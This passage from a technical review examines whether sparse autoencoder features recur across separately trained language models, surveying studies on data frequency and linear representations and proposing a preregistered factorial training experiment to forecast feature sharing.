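Those frequencies concern the text used to train or test an SAE. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied the text used to train the language model itself. They examined factual relations such as countries and their capitals, each made up of pairs of a subject (France) and an object (Paris). A relation has a linear representation, in their sense, if one matrix W and one vector b approximately turn the activation s for any subject into the activation o from which the model produces the object:

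o ≈ Ws + b

They estimated W and b from eight examples per relation. They tested these estimates by using them to edit a subject's activation so that the model would give a different answer, such as that Miles Davis played the guitar instead of the trumpet. The relation's causality score is the share of edits that work.

Merullo and colleagues then counted how often each subject and object appeared together in the training text, at eight points in the training of two OLMo models. These counts correlated with causality at 0.82, more strongly than counts of subjects or objects alone. Relations reached an average score above 0.9 once their pairs had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B and about 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the threshold was about 2,000. It didn't seem to matter whether a relation passed the threshold early or late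 in training.

The OLMo-7B threshold is the closest thing in the literature to a minimum amount of data for a feature. Suppose two 7-billion-parameter models read about the same countries and capitals, but each pair appears 5,000 times in A's text and 500 times in B's. The threshold predicts a linear representation in A. It gives no firm prediction for B, because Merullo and colleagues sometimes treat it as a requirement but also say that linear representations can form below it. Even if both models had a linear representation, that would not show that their features matched, because nobody compared W between models.

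The thresholds also come from observational data, so facts that appear often may be easier to represent for reasons other than their frequency. Three models are also too few to show how the threshold depends on model size. A direct test would be to train models on text in which the same facts appear different numbers of times.

Merullo and colleagues fitted a predictor on one model and tested it on another, but it works backwards from the model to its training text, using how linear a relation is to estimate how often a term appeared. When the predictor was fitted on OLMo-7B and tested on GPT-J, its estimates of how often objects appeared were within a factor of ten in 65% of cases, compared with 31% for always guessing the average. When it was fitted on GPT-J and tested on OLMo-7B, the figures were 49% and 41%. Individual estimates could be far off. "Princess Diana" appears 27,094 times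 in GPT-J's training text, but the estimate was 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry. The link between frequency and linearity therefore holds across models to some extent, but is too loose to predict individual features.

### Predicting similarity between unseen models

No published study seems to have predicted whether individual features recur in a separately trained model and tested the predictions on held-out models. *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* (Lin, Herbst and Jegelka, 2026) does so for the similarity of whole layers. It trains a network, PARIS, to predict how similar two layers from different models are without running either model, and tests it on held-out models.

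Lin and colleagues first trained 2,000 ResNets and 1,350 vision transformers of various widths and depths on two sets of small photographs. They used half the models to train PARIS and a separate quarter to test it. For each layer, PARIS receives a graph of all the computations leading up to that layer, with the trained weights attached to the connections. Reordering the neurons only relabels the graph, so it doesn't affect the prediction. PARIS learned to predict five similarity measures, including CKA and mutual nearest neighbors, which the researchers had calculated from the models' activations on 1,000 images.

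The version of PARIS that processes both layers together ranked unseen pairs more accurately than all eight alternatives. One alternative used only metadata, such as a layer's depth, its size and the number of parameters before it. For model stitching, PARIS chose five of 20 possible connections between models, and the best of the five lost less accuracy than connections chosen by the other methods.

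This shows that similarity between unseen networks is predictable, but PARIS needs the trained weights of both. A developer deciding how to train model B doesn't have B's weights yet, and once B is trained, it is easy to run 1,000 images through it and measure the similarity directly. The metadata baseline is closer to a real forecast because all its inputs are known before training. However, it could not learn the effect of the optimizer or training length, because every model in a family used the same recipe.

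The test models may also have been easy cases. The ResNets had only 16 combinations of width and depth. If Lin and colleagues split the models at random, nearly every test model would have differed from some training models only in its seed, so PARIS would rarely have been tested on a combination it had not seen in training.

In *To Align or Not To Align*, Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić (2026) studied a different prediction problem, which was how well pairs of models work together. In one task, they connected a vision model to a language model with a small adapter and measured how often the pair found the right caption for a picture. In the other, they averaged the weights of two fine-tuned copies of a model and measured how much accuracy remained. They fitted regressions that predicted success from each model's size, family and type of training.

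| Cases left out of the fit | Correlation for captions | Correlation for averaged weights |
|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of the pairs | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| One whole model family (captions) or base model (weights) | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| One whole type of training | 0.46 | −0.54 |

With a random split, the regression was trained on other pairs from every family, so it could learn how well each family usually did. It had no such information about a new family, and for a new type of training its ranking of averaged models was closer to backward than to correct. A forecast of feature sharing based on metadata could fail in the same way, but the PARIS results don't show whether it would, because they measure success at combining models, which is not the same as sharing features.

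Gröger and colleagues also report a possible input that can be measured before training. They measured the overlap in nearest neighbors between pairs of model families with random weights, then between the trained versions. The two overlaps had a correlation of 0.69 for vision models and 0.91 for text models. Part of this correlation probably comes from architecture, since an untrained network already represents some inputs as more alike than others. In text models it could also come from tokenizers, because two untrained networks that split text the same way should have more nearest neighbors in common. The researchers did not fit a rule to these pairs and test it on new families. The correlations also come from only 21 vision pairs and 42 text pairs, which are not independent because many of them share a family.

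## Experiments that would fit and test a forecast

Fitting and testing a feature-level forecast would take a statistical model, a set of training runs and tests agreed in advance. Most parts of the design proposed below come from published work, but nobody has run it as a whole, and its worked examples use made-up numbers.

### A model for the probability of a match

Let p be the probability that feature i of model A has a match in model B. Statisticians usually model a probability through its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 50% and 1.39 when p is 80%. Log-odds can take any value, so adding up several effects never gives a probability above 1. The proposed model is

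log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b·xᵢ + c·z_AB + d·(xᵢ × z_AB) + u_A + u_B

The list xᵢ contains properties of the feature, such as how common and how complex it is, and how reliably SAEs with different seeds find it in A. The list z_AB contains properties of the pair:

- the share of training data they have in common
- whether they have the same tokenizer, architecture, objective and optimizer
- the size of the smaller model
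- the length of the shorter training run

The products of the two lists are interactions, which let the effect of rarity, for example, depend on size. The random effects u_A and u_B, one number per model, account for a model's tendency to match more or less often than expected from its recipe. The fit estimates their typical magnitude, σ.

How common the feature is in B's training text is an input that depends on both the feature and the pair of networks. Overall data overlap can't replace it, because two training sets could share 90% of their documents and still differ tenfold in how much French they contain.

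Suppose the French latent has log-odds of 1.5, or an 82% chance of a match, when B has the same recipe as A. If a tenfold cut in French lowers the log-odds by 0.8, the chance falls to 67%. If a different tokenizer lowers them by another 0.5, it falls to 55%. In larger models, an interaction might halve the effect of rarity, which would raise the chance to 65%. But u_B is unknown for a new model. If σ is 0.7, the 55% becomes a range from about 24% to 83%, and an error in u_B would shift the forecasts for all of B's features in the same direction.

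The forecasting model also needs separate terms for Muon pairs and AdamW pairs. If two Muon models share 70% of their features and two AdamW models share 50%, a single "same optimizer" term would average them to 60%, which is too low for the Muon pair and too high for the AdamW pair.

Researchers would have to fix the definition of a match, the chance baseline and the stability ceiling before fitting a forecast. They could also record a stricter outcome, whether matched latents pass an output test that compares the effects of removing each one. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched latents pass this test alongside how many have similar directions. In the image model DINOv2, the share that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11, so a forecast of this outcome would have to account for the layer.

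### Why pairs are not separate pieces of evidence

Mahner and colleagues compared 162 vision models, which form 162 × 161 / 2 = 13,041 pairs. The pairs are not independent, because each model appears in 161 of them and one unusual network therefore changes 161 scores.

Treating the pairs as independent can make the standard error about ten times too small. Suppose each pair's score is an average plus an effect for each of its two models plus noise, and both effects and the noise have variance σ². The variance of the overall mean is then about 4σ²/162, but assuming independence gives 3σ²/13,041. The random effects in the statistical model correct for this. A simpler check is to resample whole models, keep all the pairs among them, and see how much the estimates vary.

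Models that share part of their training provide less independent evidence. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) found that language models disagree less in their predictions the more training they shared before branching. Features within a model aren't independent either. A study of two models with 16,000 latents each has 16,000 outcomes, but they all come from one pair of models.

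The same problem affects how researchers divide data for testing. If they set aside 32 of the 162 models, 8,385 pairs remain for fitting. Another 4,160 pairs contain one held-out model, and 496 contain two. The pairs with one held-out model match the practical problem, in which a team has studied one model and wants to know about another. Splitting the pairs at random would instead put nearly every model in both the fitting and test data.

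### What existing models could test

Several open suites contain repeated runs of one recipe, which researchers need to separate the effect of the seed from everything else. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds runs to five sizes of Pythia, for a total of ten seeds each. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) includes 1,050 models trained on 25 datasets. Delphi is a suite from Marin, an open project for training language models, and Parc is the set of 18 models from *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*.

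| Suite | Parameters | Runs | Checkpoints | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14M–12B | One at each of 10 sizes | 154 per run | Size |
| PolyPythias | 14M–410M | 10 at each of 5 sizes | 154 per run | Seed, size |
| DataDecide | 4M–1B | 3 for each of 25 datasets at 14 sizes | Over 30,000 in total | Data, seed, size |
| Delphi | 447M–9.7B | 3 at each of 11 sizes | Some from during training | Seed, size, amount of data |
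| Parc | 130M–169M | 6 for each of 3 architectures | 73 per run | Architecture, seed |

DataDecide would allow a feature-level test without training any new language models. One of its datasets is Dolma, a mixture of web text, code and other sources, and others are versions of Dolma without code or without Reddit posts. A researcher could find the latents for code in a model trained on the full mixture, then predict that fewer of them will have matches in a model trained without code. All other latents should recur about as often as they do between models that differ only in seed. Web pages contain some code too, so the researcher would need to predict how far the match rate will fall. The suite also includes blends of Dolma with a second dataset at 25%, 50% and 75%, so the data changes in steps.

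Each suite has gaps. In DataDecide, the second and third seeds for models below 1B parameters stop after 25% of the planned computation, so only the 1B models have three complete runs. Parc's models trained for only 4,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens. Pythia had trained on that many tokens by about step 1,000, when the seeds that Fehlauer and colleagues compared were still diverging. Among the Delphi models with repeated seeds, the larger ones were mostly trained on more text, so the effects of size and training length are hard to separate.

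Intermediate checkpoints are also a poor substitute for shorter training runs. Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of training, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that Pythia's intermediate checkpoints never went through this final stage. To measure the effect of training length, the team trained small models with a separate final stage for each length.

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses frequent checkpoints from larger models (OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and LLM360, with up to 13 billion parameters). But most released models were trained with only one seed, and *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that the field would benefit from more open models trained under controlled conditions. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten Llama-2-7B models trained with different seeds, which would help, but the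 team that trained them had not released the checkpoints.

### A factorial design and its cost

None of the five suites varies the tokenizer, optimizer or objective while holding the rest of the recipe fixed. A factorial experiment would do this by training a model with each combination of settings. Two settings for each of five factors would give 2⁵ = 32 recipes.

| Factor | One setting | Other setting |
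|---|---|---|
| French in the training text | 10% | 1% |
| Tokenizer | Pythia's | Llama 3's |
| Architecture | Transformer | Mamba-2 |
| Objective | Predict the next token | Predict the next several tokens |
| Optimizer | AdamW | Muon |

Three seeds for each recipe would make 96 runs. Magnusson and colleagues estimate the cost of training as 6 × parameters × tokens. A model with 300 million parameters and 10 billion tokens then needs

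6 × (3 × 10⁸) × 10¹⁰ = 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations

and 96 of them need about 1.7 × 10²¹. A processor that sustains 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would take 67 days, so a machine with eight of them would take a little over a week. Training two SAEs on one layer of each model would add about 6%, assuming that layer has 1,024 dimensions and each SAE has 16,384 latents and a billion training tokens. For comparison, the largest Delphi run used 10²³ operations, according to the model card for Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*.

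The 96 models would form 4,560 pairs. Of these, 96 would differ only in the seed, and 720 would differ in exactly one factor, with 144 pairs for each factor. The rest would show how the effects of several differences combine.

A half-fraction trains only 16 of the recipes, which halves the compute. To choose them, researchers code the two settings of each factor as +1 and −1 and keep the recipes whose five codes multiply to +1. In these recipes, the product of the codes for tokenizer and optimizer always equals the product of the other three codes. The experiment therefore can't distinguish an interaction between tokenizer and optimizer from a three-way interaction among data, architecture and objective. It also can't separate the effect of any single factor from the interaction among the other four. Experimenters often accept this because interactions among many factors tend to be small.

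A quarter-fraction, with eight recipes, would mix the effects of single factors with two-way interactions. That would be unwise here because Muon's effect differed by architecture, raising the probe scores of two and slightly lowering that of a third.

The half-fraction also limits comparisons between models. All 16 recipes have a factor product of +1, and changing one factor would make it −1, so any two recipes differ in either two or four factors. This means no pair differs only in tokenizer. Researchers could still calculate the tokenizer's effect from the available pairs, but only by assuming that there are no interactions among three or more differences.

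The half-fraction would work better as a first stage. Researchers would train 48 models, fit the forecast, and publish predictions for the other 16 recipes before training them. This would take as much compute as the full design. Every pair with one model from each half would differ in one, three or five factors, while no pair used in the fit would differ in any of those numbers of factors.

Two levels of French aren't enough to find a threshold, so the study would also need intermediate and lower amounts. Training one recipe with 3%, 0.3% and 0.1% French, with three seeds each, would take nine more runs and about 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations.

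Some runs will probably go wrong. Two of the ten 410M models in PolyPythias had sudden spikes in their loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. With three seeds per recipe, one such run would distort a third of the recipe's data, so researchers should decide in advance which runs to exclude. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues excluded Pythia models whose loss was more than 0.01 nats per byte above the median for their size, which left six to ten models at each size. They note that such a filter can make seeds look more alike than they are, so researchers should report results with and without it.

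### Planting known features

When a latent in A has no match in B, either B lacks the feature or an SAE missed it. Researchers can measure how often SAEs miss features by training them on synthetic data in which every feature is known. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations from 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions, with about 34 features active at a time. Some features are far more common than others, some tend to occur together, and some can be active only when a broader feature is, as "golden retriever" requires "dog". An SAE with 4,096 latents takes 15 to 20 minutes to train on these data.

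The benchmark contains only one synthetic model, but a test of universality needs two. *Integrated Research Implementation Plan* (2026), an unreviewed research plan, proposes generating pairs of models that share between 50% and 100% of their features and differ by a known rotation. The improvements and correlations it reports are expected rather than measured, but the basic design is sound. Researchers would train SAEs on both synthetic models, match the latents as they would for real models, and compare the matches with the features the two models are known to share.

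This gives two error rates. Let t be the share of truly shared features that the procedure matches, and f the share of unshared features that it matches by mistake. If s is the true share of common features, the measured match rate is m = st + (1 − s)f, so

s = (m − f) / (t − f)

If t = 0.70, f = 0.05 and the measured rate is 0.44, the true share is 0.60. This correction resembles the earlier one for chance and the ceiling, but researchers can now calculate t separately for common and rare features. If t is 0.90 for common features and 0.30 for rare ones, with no false matches, a measured rate of 0.27 among rare features would mean the models share 90% of them.

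The procedure for matching features needs controls. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tests evaluation methods on a perfect SAE, built from the true directions and activations, and on three broken ones, two with random weights and one with shuffled directions. A matching procedure should recover the true overlap with perfect SAEs and find almost no overlap with broken ones. If it finds too little overlap even with perfect SAEs, the matching procedure is at fault.

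Features are probably easier to find in synthetic activations than in real ones, because every synthetic feature is a direction by construction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound, in that an SAE that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real model. If real features are harder to find, the true t is lower than the synthetic t, and the formula will underestimate how much two models share.

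Synthetic activations also leave out the training of the language model. To include it, researchers could plant features in the training text, for example by adding an invented dialect to 1% of A's documents and 0.1% of B's. They would then know exactly how often the dialect appeared in each model's training data. Even if B's SAE had no latent for the dialect, a simple probe could test whether B's activations distinguish it from other text.

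### Tests agreed in advance

Forecasts should be published before the training runs that test them. Delphi is a precedent, in which Marin registered a prediction for the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter model, based on runs that used 300 times less computation, and came within 0.2%. Forecasters of shared features would need to publish a probability for each latent, along with the matching code and the threshold.

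Registering a forecast before training also limits researchers to inputs that exist by then. Van der Wal and colleagues used weight statistics to identify which 410M models would perform badly, but reliable predictions required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps. A developer deciding how to train a model needs the prediction before training starts.

The test set should contain whole model families that were not used to fit the forecast, because earlier predictors of how well models work together did much worse on new families than on new pairs from known ones. New seeds of a familiar training recipe are useful as an easier test.

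The probabilities should also be calibrated, so that about 70% of the features with a forecast of 70% recur. The Brier score combines calibration and the ability to separate features that recur from those that don't in one number. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the feature has a match and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if there is a match and 0.49 if there isn't.

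Intervals may be hardest to calibrate for models larger than those in the fit. In a simulation in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, standard 95% intervals for the performance of larger models had a joint coverage of only 61%. Part of the shortfall is expected, because joint coverage presumably requires every interval to contain the true value at once, and even three perfectly calibrated, independent intervals would do that only 86% of the time. As a remedy, *Conformalized Scaling Laws* proposes setting the width of the intervals from the errors on data left out of the fit.

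Several simple rules could turn out to be hard to beat:

- Give every feature the average recurrence rate.
- Use only how often the latent is active.
- Use the six statistics from Lim and colleagues, which predict whether another SAE will find the latent in the same model.
- Check whether the feature has a match in a third model, C, that already exists.

Checking whether a feature has a match in network C could be the strongest simple rule, since the GPT-2 neurons that recurred in one copy of the model usually recurred in all of them. A simple rule also worked well when Magnusson and colleagues tried to predict which of two datasets would produce the better 1B-parameter model. They trained one 150M-parameter model on each dataset and chose the dataset whose model performed better. This choice was right about 80% of the time, and none of eight methods based on scaling laws did better for the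 same amount of computation.

Finally, the forecast should predict the effect of a deliberate change. Before training the models on data with 0.3% French, researchers could register how many French latents they predict will have a match. Passing this test would show that rarity itself matters, which the other tests can't establish because rare features also happen to be complex.

### From small runs to large models

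The factorial models would have 300 million parameters, whereas developers care about models hundreds or thousands of times larger. Some evidence suggests that trends continue across sizes. In PolyPythias, measures of how linguistic information develops during training had average correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 between model sizes. But a high correlation shows only that the curves have similar shapes, so two sizes could still end with very different amounts of shared structure.

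Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement between the predictions of similar models falls with the number of parameters N as N^−γ, with γ between 0.118 and 0.200 for the public families they fitted. Pythia's value of 0.138 means that a tenfold increase in size reduces disagreement by 27%. Extrapolating from Pythia's five smaller sizes to 6.9 billion parameters gives a disagreement of about 0.0207 nats per byte. The only available pair of that size had a disagreement of 0.0239, 15% higher. That pair came from an older release whose training text had duplicate documents removed, so size may not explain the error.

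Disagreement also shrank more slowly for tokens that are hard to predict. A single exponent would therefore be too optimistic for some features, which is a reason to include interactions between size and feature properties. All these results are about models' predictions rather than their features.

Thresholds make extrapolation harder. Marin reports that accuracy on some tests stays near chance in small models while the probability of the right answer improves smoothly. A match rate could likewise stay flat while similarities rise steadily but remain just below 0.7. Researchers should therefore forecast the similarity itself as well as whether it passes the threshold.

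Researchers could test extrapolation with little compute by using the Delphi models. They could fit the effect of size using models up to 3.4 billion parameters, register a forecast for the three seeds at 9.7 billion, and then compare those models' features. This would test only pairs that differ in their seed. Simon and colleagues want researchers to state explicitly where theories of deep learning stop applying, and anyone registering a forecast should likewise state which sizes and kinds of model it covers.

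### What would count against the forecast

A forecast could reasonably count as successful if it achieves a lower Brier score than the best simple rule on held-out families, and if that advantage remains when whole models are resampled. Its probabilities should also match observed rates to within about ten percentage points in each probability range. Both criteria would need to be fixed before training.

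If the forecast did no better than checking for a match in C, the measured properties of features and recipes would add nothing useful. If it worked for new seeds but failed for new families, it would describe familiar recipes and not the causes of sharing. The forecast would also fail if the effect of a deliberate change fell outside the registered range. Suppose the forecast is that cutting French tenfold will lower the match rate from 82% to between 58% and 75%, and the observed rate is 81%. The rule might still predict well for ordinary pairs of models, but a developer could not rely on it to predict the effect of changing the data.

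Chance also limits how accurate any forecast can be. If every feature recurs in 60% of seeds, a forecast based only on the recipe can't have an expected Brier score below 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If 60% of features always recur and the rest never do, the limit is zero. Modular addition resembles the first case, because the starting weights determine which of many equally good frequencies survive. Researchers could estimate the limit for small language models from the ten seeds in PolyPythias before training anything new. If it is close to the score from always forecasting the average recurrence rate, feature-level forecasts from recipes would not be worth attempting at those sizes.
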